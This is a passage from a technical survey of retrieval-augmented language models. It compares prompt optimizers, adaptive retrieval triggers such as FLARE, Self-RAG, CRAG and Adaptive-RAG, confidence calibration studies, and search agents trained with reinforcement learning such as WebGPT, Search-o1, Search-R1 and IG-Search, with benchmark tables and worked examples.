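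*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the program on a few questions and records each step's inputs and outputs. A language model then uses these records and the scores to diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt of one step. GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better on the same questions. It also keeps prompts that do best on particular questions, even if their average is lower, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

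The starting prompt for the second HotpotQA query only told the model to produce a query from the question and the first summary. GEPA expanded this into detailed instructions to look for what the first search had missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

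With GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA scores rose from 38.0 to 58.0 with a later version of MIPRO and to 69.0 with GEPA. Some of this gain probably comes from teaching the model how short the reference answers are. Prompts that GEPA had tuned for the smaller Qwen3 8B still scored 65.7 on GPT-4.1 mini, so a developer may not have to tune prompts from scratch when changing models.

Newer models do not always gain as much. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA with an optimizer driven by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads the log of every step before it proposes a change. On HotpotQA, both optimizers changed only the prompts.

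| Model | Starting prompts (EM) | GEPA (EM) | FAPO (EM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.1 | 67.6 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.6 | 56.2 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.6 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

GEPA added less than a point for GPT-5.4 mini, while FAPO added 14, so GEPA missed better prompts for that model.

### Testing, limits and logs

A developer can test each step of a script separately. To check the second query, for example, the developer can supply the summary "Ida Moll designed the Halden bridge" and see whether the model writes a query for Moll's birthplace. A program can also include its own checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code for a DSPy program whose third step checks whether the answer is faithful to the retrieved passages.

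The script also limits the number of searches and model calls. Kassianik and colleagues built their HotpotQA pipeline in LangGraph, a framework that represents a program as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges determine which step follows. The pipeline has two search nodes and four model nodes and cannot loop, so every question takes two searches and four model calls. Graph and workflow frameworks like LangGraph share DSP's basic design, in which named steps pass data along routes the developer has written. Many leave the prompts to the developer, whereas DSPy tunes them.

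Logs are easier to interpret when every step has a known job. FAPO uses logs to sort failures by cause, such as missing evidence or a badly formatted answer. ReAct also leaves a readable record, but its steps differ from question to question, which makes failures harder to group.

Small models are well suited to small tasks. *LangProBe* (Tan, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 2,000 combinations of tasks, programs, optimizers and models. Across its datasets, GPT-4o mini with tuned programs scored about 12% higher than GPT-4o called directly, at half the cost. Programs with retrieval helped most on questions about obscure facts. Extra steps could also hurt, because a false statement or formatting error in one step carried over into the next. Some programs did worse than a single model call.

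### Questions that do not fit the script

A two-search program suits HotpotQA, whose questions need two articles. Suppose a user asks which is older, the Halden bridge or the university where its designer studied. The program has to find the designer, the university and the university's founding date, so it runs out of searches before the last step. For a question about the bridge's height, the second search is unnecessary and may add distractors.

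The programmer can leave a limited choice to the model. One DSP search function allows up to three searches and stops early if the model writes "N/A" instead of a query. This saves work on easy questions but does not help with a question that needs a fourth search.

HoVer is an example of how much a wrong guess about the number of steps can hurt a program. Its claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles, and the starting program made three searches. GEPA could change only the prompts, but FAPO could also change the code once it found from the logs that prompts were not the main problem. FAPO extended the program to four or five searches, with several queries in each.

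| Model | Starting program (HoVer score) | GEPA | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.9 | 59.7 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26.3 | 31.8 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.9 | 54.0 | 86.7 |

FAPO's scores varied a lot between its three runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini, but its gains over GEPA are large for all three models. An optimizer can therefore repair a script that is too short for its task, as long as the training questions reveal the problem. Meta-Harness, which *HERO* (2026) uses as a baseline, also searches over both control flow and prompts. The resulting program is still the same for every question, so it can fail on a question with a new structure.

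An, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Let Agents Design How They Search*, let an agent choose the order of its searches and tuned its tools instead. Over ten rounds, Claude Code read records of the agent's searches and rewrote the tools, the instructions and the files prepared from the document collection. For a collection of web pages, it built an index of page titles and a tool that finds passages within a chosen page. On 800 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research, the agent, GPT-5.4 nano, answered 71.6% correctly with basic file-search tools, 75.6% after the instructions alone were tuned and 78.4% after everything was tuned. The prepared files may need updating whenever someone adds or revises documents in the collection.

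## Retrieving only when needed: uncertainty triggers, self-checks and routing

A scripted program usually runs the same number of searches for every question, and IRCoT searches after almost every sentence of its reasoning. Both search even when the model could answer from its weights. Adaptive retrieval makes each search depend on a signal, such as the model's uncertainty, the quality of the passages or the difficulty of the question.

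### When a search does harm

Unnecessary searches slow down answers. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) reports that a direct answer took 0.35 seconds, an answer after one search took 3.08 seconds, and an answer using a loop of searches like IRCoT's took 27.18 seconds.

Retrieved passages can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. One question was about a famous corporate logo that changed to a flat sans serif font in its first major change since 1999. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "Google" from memory. When another system retrieved passages for the same question, some of them were about Microsoft, and GPT-3.5 answered "Microsoft".

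The next table compares answering from memory with searching once for every question. The ChatGPT figures come from *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the GPT-3.5 figures from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), and the Llama figures from *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Dataset | Correct, no retrieval | Correct, always one search |
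|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | PopQA (obscure people and things) | 29.3% | 50.8% |
| ChatGPT | TriviaQA | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| ChatGPT | PubHealth (claims about public health) | 70.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 72.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% |

Retrieval helped most where the model knew least. On TriviaQA, where ChatGPT already knew most of the answers, it cost more than eight points.

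### FLARE: searching when a word looks uncertain

FLARE (forward-looking active retrieval) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words. Jiang and colleagues designed it for answers of several sentences, and it needs no training.

1. The system searches with the question, and the model drafts the first sentence from the results.
2. For each later sentence, the model writes a draft without any passages.
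3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the draft.
4. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a query, searches, and has the model write the sentence again with the new passages in its prompt.

Suppose a model is asked where the designer of the Halden bridge was born. It has already written that Ida Moll designed the bridge, and it now drafts "Moll was born in Oslo, Norway", which is false. The probabilities in this example are invented.

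| Token | Moll | was | born | in | Oslo | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

With θ at 0.8, "Oslo" triggers a search. A false word can mislead the retriever, so FLARE first deletes every token with a probability below a second threshold, β. With β at 0.4, the query becomes "Moll was born in, Norway". "Norway" survives because it is very likely once the model has written "Oslo", but Moll's name should still lead BM25 to the biography. After the search, the model writes "Moll was born in Aarhus, Denmark". FLARE can instead have a model write a question about the doubtful words, such as "In which city was Moll born?". The two kinds of query worked about equally well.

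If the model had given "Oslo" a probability of 0.85, FLARE would not have searched, and the false sentence would have stayed in the answer.

On 2WikiMultihopQA with GPT-3.5, FLARE scored 51.0 on exact match, compared with 39.4 for a single search and 47.8 for follow-up questions in the style of Self-Ask. Most of the gain came from the choice of query. When the system searched for every sentence, it scored 48.8 with a draft of the next sentence as the query and 39.0 with the previous sentence, as in IRCoT. Deleting low-confidence tokens from the draft raised the score to 51.0. Searching for more than about 60% of sentences did not improve the score on this dataset. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once more than half of the sentences triggered a search, so limiting searches helped there. FLARE scored 77.3, compared with 72.9 without retrieval.

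The gains were small on long answers to ambiguous questions and not significant on a dialogue dataset or on open-ended explanations. The best θ was 0.4 on StrategyQA and 0.8 on the other datasets. The system also has to generate every sentence that triggers a search twice, once as a draft and once as the final version.

FLARE did less well in a test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B. It beat a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA, with 42.4% of answers correct against 37.4%, but did worse on HotpotQA (37.2% against 41.0%) and Natural Questions (45.0% against 49.6%). The full version of IRCoT beat FLARE on all three datasets. The previous-sentence baseline that FLARE had beaten was a simplified version of IRCoT that discarded the passages from earlier searches.

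### Self-RAG: training the model to grade itself

Self-RAG trains a model to write its judgements into its output as special "reflection tokens". There are four kinds.

| Judgement | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Would retrieval help here? | yes, no, continue with the same passage |
| Is this passage relevant? | relevant, irrelevant |
| Does the passage support what the model wrote? | fully, partially, not at all |
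| Is the response useful? | 1 to 5 |

Before each sentence, the model predicts whether to retrieve. If so, it reads several passages in parallel, writes a candidate sentence from each and grades every candidate. The system ranks the candidates by

score = p(sentence) + w₁ × p(relevant) + w₂ × p(fully supported) + w₃ × p(usefulness 5)

The three grades had weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Suppose one passage says that Ida Moll drew the plans for the Halden crossing and another is about the Halden bridge club. From the first, the model writes "Ida Moll designed it", with a probability of 0.5 and grades of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The score is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.5. From the second, it writes "The Halden bridge club designed it", with a probability of 0.6 and grades of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, for a score of 1.25. The first sentence scores higher, although the second is more probable.

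Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label 4,000 to 20,000 examples for each kind of grade, then used these to train a critic, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The critic agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of grade. It then added reflection tokens and passages to 150,000 examples of instructions and responses. A second Llama 2 model learned from these examples to produce the text and the tokens together, so the critic is not needed after training.

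The 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model answered 54.9% of PopQA questions and 66.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and judged 72.4% of PubHealth claims correctly. A Llama 2 model trained on the same examples without passages or reflection tokens, and which searched once for every question, scored 48.7%, 57.3% and 64.3%, so the reflection tokens helped beyond the effect of extra training data. Self-RAG still did worse on TriviaQA than ChatGPT without retrieval.

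The retrieval signal is weaker than the design suggests. GPT-4's labels reflect whether outside documents would improve a response, not whether the smaller Llama model already knows the answer. The team also influenced the decision by triggering a search whenever the probability of "yes" passed 0.2, to encourage frequent retrieval, and by setting the threshold to 0 on a dataset that required citations.

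Self-RAG also depends on its training. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Llama 2 model without training on the tokens scored 29.0% on PopQA with Self-RAG and 50.5% with ordinary RAG. A developer who wants to use a newer model has to repeat the training, which is impossible if the model is available only through a basic API.

### Corrective RAG: checking the passages and changing the source

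Corrective RAG (CRAG) always searches, then checks the retrieved passages. Its evaluator, a fine-tuned T5 model with 770 million parameters, scores each passage's relevance to the question between −1 and 1. CRAG uses these scores to choose one of three actions.

- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above an upper threshold (0.59 on PopQA). The system splits the passages into strips of a few sentences, discards the strips that score poorly and gives the rest to the reader.
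- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below a lower threshold (−0.99 on PopQA). The system discards them all, has ChatGPT turn the question into keywords and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** for anything in between, the system uses both the filtered passages and the web results.

CRAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9% with Llama 2, and from 52.8% to 59.8% with the model that Asai and colleagues trained. On PopQA, its evaluator judged the retrieved passages correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT under three prompts.

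Changing the source seems to have mattered less than filtering the text. Without the filtering, CRAG with Llama 2 scored 49.8%, slightly below ordinary RAG. When Yan and colleagues removed the "incorrect" action and treated those questions as ambiguous, the score fell by only half a point, to 54.4%. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found a similar pattern with the original evaluator and a different reader. On PopQA, CRAG scored 54.4% without a second source and 53.2% with an added Wikipedia search, while ordinary RAG scored 51.4%. These are single runs, so the difference of about a point between the two CRAG versions may be chance.

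CRAG's weak point is its evaluator, because it was trained on questions like those in PopQA. It labeled 88.3% of a set of school science questions ambiguous. Yalavarthi examined which words drove its scores in nine cases and concluded that it mostly matches names. It gave a low score to a correct document for the question "Who directed Titanic?", apparently because film titles were rare in its training data. For questions about a person's religion, it most often chose "correct", yet the system answered only 5% of the 40 questions correctly. A likely cause is that its training treated a passage from the Wikipedia page of the question's subject as relevant whether or not it contained the answer. Joren and colleagues' sufficient-context check is stricter, because it requires the passages to support an answer.

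### Adaptive-RAG: choosing a route before starting

Adaptive-RAG decides once, from the question alone, whether to answer from the language model's memory, search once, or run IRCoT's loop. A small classifier, another T5 model with 770 million parameters, makes this choice.

Nobody had labelled questions by the route they need, so Jeong and colleagues produced labels automatically. They ran all three routes on 400 questions from each of six datasets and labelled each question with the simplest route that gave the right answer. If all three failed, they assigned one search to questions from single-hop datasets and the loop to questions from multi-hop ones.

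The table gives average F1 over the six datasets, and time per question relative to a single search.

| Strategy | Flan-T5 3B, F1 | Flan-T5 3B, time | GPT-3.5, F1 | GPT-3.5, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 21.1 | 0.11 | 48.6 | 0.71 |
| One search | 44.3 | 1.00 | 47.0 | 1.00 |
| IRCoT for every question | 48.9 | 8.81 | 50.9 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 46.9 | 3.60 | 50.9 | 1.46 |
| Adaptive-RAG with a perfect classifier | 56.3 | 2.11 | 62.8 | 1.03 |

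With GPT-3.5, Adaptive-RAG matched the loop in less than half the time. With the smaller Flan-T5, it scored two points lower than the loop for a similar time saving. The last row gives an upper limit on what better routing could achieve, but that limit is optimistic because a perfect classifier also benefits from lucky guesses by any of the three routes.

The real classifier chose the labelled route only 54.5% of the time. Of the questions that needed no retrieval, it recognized 30.5%, sent 47% to one search and sent 22% to the loop. Classifier size made little difference, since a smaller one with 60 million parameters was right 53.5% of the time. This suggests that a question's wording contains only part of the information needed to choose a route. Whether a model can answer "Who designed the Halden bridge?" from memory depends on the model, so the labels may need redoing when a developer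 changes the reader. And because the classifier decides before any search, it can't switch routes if the first search fails.

### Does a model's confidence show whether it is right?

FLARE and Self-RAG assume that a model's confidence, or its grading of itself, indicates whether it is right. Jiang and colleagues based FLARE on earlier findings that large models tend to be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that they are right on 80% of the answers to which they give 80% confidence.

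A retrieval trigger can work even if all the confidence scores are too high, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. A developer can then find a useful threshold by trial. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of them simple uncertainty scores. One score is calculated by measuring how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, then taking the highest value in the answer. A small classifier uses this score to decide whether to search. On TriviaQA, this method searched on 22% of questions and got 65.0% right, more than always searching (61.0%) or never searching (63.6%). On HotpotQA, it searched on 99% of questions. IRCoT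 did better on HotpotQA and on 2WikiMultihopQA (45.4% right against 37.6%), because the simple method searches at most once per question.

Most of the elaborate systems in that study were poor at detecting what the model already knew. DRAGIN, a refinement of FLARE, was among the most accurate on several datasets, even though its signal was a poor indicator of what the model knew. Its gains probably came from extra searches and better queries rather than from searching at the right moments.

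Results are similar for newer models. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,000 questions from six datasets. None of the services provided usable token probabilities, which FLARE needs, so each model instead gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold chosen for that model, the system retrieved five passages and asked again. The table gives averages over the three models.

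| Policy | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 40.1 | 529 |
| Always search | 46.7 | 1,202 |
| Search equally often, but for random questions | 45.9 | 1,037 |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 48.3 | 1,540 |
| Best choice for each question, made afterwards | 52.3 | 1,055 |

The confidence trigger was better than chance at picking the questions whose answers a search would improve (AUROC 0.628), but asking for the confidence used more tokens than the skipped searches saved. The average stated confidence was 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.88 for Gemini and 0.66 for Claude, but their exact match scores were 36%, 38% and 23%. The strictness of exact match is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

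The best threshold for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 1.0, so the system searched unless the model reported complete certainty. GPT-5.5 rarely reported it, and the system searched for at least 95.8% of its questions on every dataset. Gemini reported it more often. On TriviaQA, always searching lowered Gemini's F1 from 75.6 to 74.2, while the trigger searched for only 19% of questions and scored 76.5. On Natural Questions, the trigger skipped more than half of the searches, and Gemini's F1 was 36.8, compared with 41.5 when it always searched. The difference between the trigger and always searching was statistically significant in only three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, two in the trigger's favour and one against.

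Some evidence is more encouraging. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used the probabilities of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to pick the least certain 25% of questions for retrieval. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points, about half the 17.8-point gain from searching every time. A version fine-tuned for better calibration searched for 58% of questions and got 95% of the gain it got from searching every time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a much harder setting. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict which of 87 open mathematical conjectures it could settle, and its predictions ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714.

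Training a model to state its confidence may work better than prompting it to do so. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), models trained this way made better retrieval decisions than policies of always or never searching, while prompting the untrained model for its confidence worked poorly. Newer models do not always give better confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation.

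A confidence trigger also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers to questions that the models could answer correctly in other conditions. The models gave 9% to 43% of these false answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found about 20% for a Mistral model in one setting. Searching at higher confidence levels too would catch some of these errors, but it would also add searches for answers that were already right.

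Models can be overconfident even when they are given evidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for almost all its answers. On clean evidence, these answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. A loop that searches again only when confidence is low would therefore almost never do so with GPT-5.6 Sol, despite these errors. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other text.

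## Training models to search: from WebGPT to reinforcement learning

ReAct and IRCoT use examples in the prompt to get a model to search, and most adaptive systems add a threshold or a classifier to decide when a search is worthwhile. A developer can instead train a search agent, a model that itself decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. The main difficulty is choosing what to reward, because question-answering datasets seldom show which searches a good researcher would have made.

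### WebGPT: learning from human browsing and preferences

OpenAI's early approach was to collect the missing data from people. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model reads a summary that includes the question and the visible part of the current page, then writes one command. It can send a query to Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote an extract. The browser saves each quote with the page's title and domain. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it writes its answer from the question and the saved quotes.

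The training had three parts.

1. People answered questions with the same browser, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to issue the commands they had used. There were about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
2. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models, each with its references, and marked which one was better. A second model, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each answer a score.
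3. The team used the score to improve the answers, either by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the score, or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

The scores have a definite meaning. If two answers score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point advantage therefore means that about 73% of judges should prefer A.

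The best system had 175 billion parameters and chose among 64 answers per question. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would be unlikely to pass 50%, so the preference data probably accounts for the difference. Judges also preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, after the team removed the references to make the two harder to tell apart. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. It did better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people.

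Choosing among 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the chosen answers to the imitation-only model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the reinforcement-learned model's answers. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this is partly because browsing is unpredictable, and a model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and evaluate the results with hindsight. But the method can require up to 64 browsing sessions for one answer. It also needs thousands of hours of human choices to train a score that measures what judges like, and judges can like an answer that isn't true.

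### Search-o1: searching in the middle of a thought

By late 2024, developers had used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. A gap in such a model's knowledge can cause errors in every later step. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the word "perhaps" more than 30 times per answer on average.

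*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets this model search while it reasons. The model's instructions are to put a query between two markers whenever it lacks a fact. A program pauses the model at the closing marker, runs the query and adds the results to the chain of thought. The model was not specially trained to search, so this is still prompting, as in ReAct.

Search-o1's main addition is a step called Reason-in-Documents. Web pages are long and mostly irrelevant, and Li and colleagues found that pasting them in whole could interrupt the reasoning. Instead, the same model reads the pages in a separate call, along with the query and the reasoning so far, and writes a short extract. Only the extract enters the main reasoning chain. In the team's example, the model has to count the carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction. It looks up the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde,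 receives a sentence or two about it and continues reasoning.

The table gives exact-match (EM) scores for QwQ-32B-Preview. The "search while reasoning" row leaves out the Reason-in-Documents step.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.0 | 53.8 | 25.4 | 34.4 | 9.0 | 38.4 |
| One search | 29.6 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 10.6 | 55.2 |
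| Search while reasoning | 33.6 | 62.0 | 43.0 | 58.4 | 13.6 | 52.0 |
| Search-o1 | 34.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 58.0 | 16.6 | 56.0 |

Search-o1 averaged 44.0 across the four multi-hop datasets, compared with 41.8 without the condensing step and 33.9 for a single search. Most of the gain over a single search therefore came from being able to search again. On the single-hop questions of TriviaQA, a single search scored higher.

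Search-o1 also answered 63.6% of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, compared with 58.1% without search, a difference of 11 questions. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, did no better when it searched while reasoning (47.0%) than with a single search (47.5%). Prompting a model to search seems to work only if the model already reasons well.

### Search-R1: reinforcement learning with a search engine

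*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions and their reference answers to train a model to search. It extends the training method of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned from rewards for correct final answers. *ReSearch* (2025) appeared the same month and has a similar design.

Gradient descent could train the retriever in the original RAG model because the probability of the answer depended smoothly on the retriever's scores. This does not work when a model writes a text query for a search engine, because no gradient passes from the answer back through the search. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem, since it needs only a score for the finished attempt.

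#### One attempt, step by step

The prompt instructs the model to reason first, search if it lacks knowledge, and answer when it needs nothing more. The model puts its reasoning, search queries and final answer in separate pairs of opening and closing tags. A complete attempt, called a rollout, goes as follows.

1. The model writes until it closes a search tag or an answer tag, or stops.
2. If it has written a query, a program sends it to the retriever, wraps the top three passages in information tags and adds them to the text. The model then continues from there.
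3. If it has written an answer, the rollout ends.
4. If it has done neither, the program adds a sentence saying that the action was not correct and that the model should rethink.
5. The rollout also ends after four actions.

The retriever is E5, a dense retriever that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and stays frozen throughout. One test question was about the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained the same way but without a search engine named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston". The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model made three searches.

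| Query | What the passages provided |
|---|---|
| Curious fragrance information | Curious is a fragrance by Britney Spears |
| Britney Spears birthplace | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi |
| McComb, Mississippi location | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi |

It then correctly answered "McComb, Mississippi". The second query depends on the first result, as in Self-Ask or IRCoT, but the model had seen no worked examples of this. The third search was unnecessary, though Jin and colleagues interpret it as the model checking its answer.

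#### The reward

The reward is 1 if the model's answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. There is no separate reward for good queries, correct use of the tags or sound reasoning.

Training turns this reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than expected. In one of the two algorithms that the team tested, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts each question several times and the attempts serve as a yardstick for one another:

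Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the model makes five attempts and two are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. The other algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO learned faster, but its rewards could collapse after many steps, so Jin and colleagues used PPO, which was more stable, for their main results.

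#### Why training skips the retrieved text

A rollout contains two kinds of text: tokens that the model wrote and passages that the program inserted. If training treated them alike, a right answer would also make the model more likely to write the Wikipedia passages itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to. Neither change teaches it to search. Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens out of the loss. Leaving aside the limits that both algorithms place on the size of each update, the weights change in proportion to

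[sum over t of I(yₜ) × Aₜ × ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)] / [sum over t of I(yₜ)]

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the rollout, and π is the probability that the model gives that token. I(yₜ) is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from a passage. The model still reads the passages, since they are part of the text before yₜ, but it is not trained to produce them.

Masking raised average EM over seven datasets from 34.3 to 43.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.2 to 30.3 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

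#### Results by model size

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 500 steps, then tested them on those two datasets and five others. The table gives the average EM for each model size. For the trained systems, it uses the better of two starting models, one that had already learned to follow instructions and one that had not.

| Model size | One search | IRCoT | Search-o1's prompting | Trained, no search | Search-R1 |
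|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 27.0 | 18.1 | 25.5 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| 7 billion | 30.4 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 27.6 | 43.1 |
| 14 billion | 28.1 | 22.1 | 31.0 | 35.7 | 47.9 |

(The paper prints 23.9 as IRCoT's average at 7 billion, but its seven scores average 22.6.)

At 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 beat a single search on every dataset. It scored 48.0 against 34.9 on Natural Questions, 43.3 against 29.9 on HotpotQA, and 19.6 against 5.8 on MuSiQue, which it had not seen in training. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gained less. The version that started without instruction training scored 4.9 on MuSiQue, about the same as a single search.

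These comparisons favor Search-R1, because the single-search and IRCoT systems had no training on the datasets. Training alone teaches a model how short the reference answers are, which matters a lot under exact match. At 14 billion parameters, a model trained without search scored 35.7, well above an untrained model with one search. The gain from 35.7 to Search-R1's 47.9 is better evidence that searching helped, since both models had the same training data. The paper does not include a model trained the same way but limited to one search, which would be a fairer baseline.

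The number of passages retrieved per search also affected training. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5 with one passage, 43.1 with three and 40.0 with five. Jin and colleagues suggest that extra irrelevant passages may teach the model to ignore what it retrieves, much as BART learned to ignore passages in RAG's failed story-writing trials.

### Good searches and lucky guesses earn the same reward

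A reward based only on the final answer doesn't measure how good the searches were. Suppose a model tries twice to answer the question "In which country was the designer of the Halden bridge born?", where the bridge is fictional. In one attempt, it looks up the designer, finds Ida Moll, looks up Moll and answers "Denmark". In the other, it retrieves a passage about the Halden bridge club and guesses "Denmark". Both attempts score 1, so training reinforces the useless query as strongly as the good ones.

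The model also learns nothing when all five attempts at a hard question fail, because every reward and every advantage is 0, even if one attempt found both passages and misread the second. All five attempts are most likely to fail early in training and on difficult multi-hop questions, where the model most needs guidance.

#### Rewarding each search

IG-Search, which Liang and colleagues published in 2026, scores every search by its information gain. The score is the amount by which the retrieved passages raise the model's confidence in the right answer, compared with random passages:

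IGₜ = log π(a* | passages from search t) − average of log π(a* | random passages)

Here a* is the reference answer, and the logarithms are averaged over its tokens. The random passages come from searches for other questions in the same batch, and the average covers three sets of them. Comparing with random text rather than no text keeps the input length similar, so the score measures the content of the passages.

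One training question was who the father of the father of modern experimental psychology was. The model searched for the father of modern experimental psychology and found a passage that names both Wilhelm Wundt and his father, Maximilian. The log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" was −1.82 with this passage and −3.54 with random ones, a gain of 1.72, which means the probability per token rose from about 3% to about 16%.

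Training multiplies the gain by 0.3, divides the result evenly among the tokens of the search query, and adds each share to that token's advantage. In a five-token query, each token gets an extra 0.10 even if every attempt at the question failed. Without the division, the model learned to write needlessly long queries that collected more reward, and average EM fell from 43.0 to 40.8.

The score can be misleading when the model already knows the answer. In one example, the model was asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed and retrieved a relevant passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The passage left it slightly less sure of the correct answer, 1889, than random passages did, so the gain was −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore gains between −0.5 and 0.5. They also shrink larger negative gains to a tenth of their size, because full penalties made the model stop searching.

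At 3 billion parameters, IG-Search averaged 43.0, compared with 41.4 for the best method that rewarded whole attempts and 40.3 for the same system without information gain. At 7 billion, it averaged 47.9, compared with 46.0 for the best method that rewarded whole attempts. It also searched more selectively than AutoRefine, the system it builds on. IG-Search used 1.3 searches per single-hop question and 2.4 per multi-hop question, while AutoRefine used 2.0 and 2.3. Computing the information gains added about 6.4% to the training time.

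The score measures whether passages make the reference answer more likely, but a passage can do that without supporting the answer. For example, a passage that mentions Denmark in passing could raise the probability of "Denmark" for the Halden question even if it contains nothing about Moll.

### Over-search

Over-search is searching that the answer does not require. An agent may search for something it already knows or keep searching after it has found enough evidence. Each extra search adds delay and text to read, and may bring in distractors.

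A reward for correct answers encourages over-search because searching can help and carries no penalty. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward based only on the answer's F1 score. By step 50, the model searched in almost every attempt. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence.

They then measured over-search in several trained agents. They report how often an agent searches on questions its model can answer correctly without searching, and what share of searches are redundant, meaning that the model's own answer to the query agrees with the passages. This second measure is narrower than the one they used during training. The table gives averages over seven datasets for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. A language model judged accuracy, so the scores are not comparable with exact-match scores.

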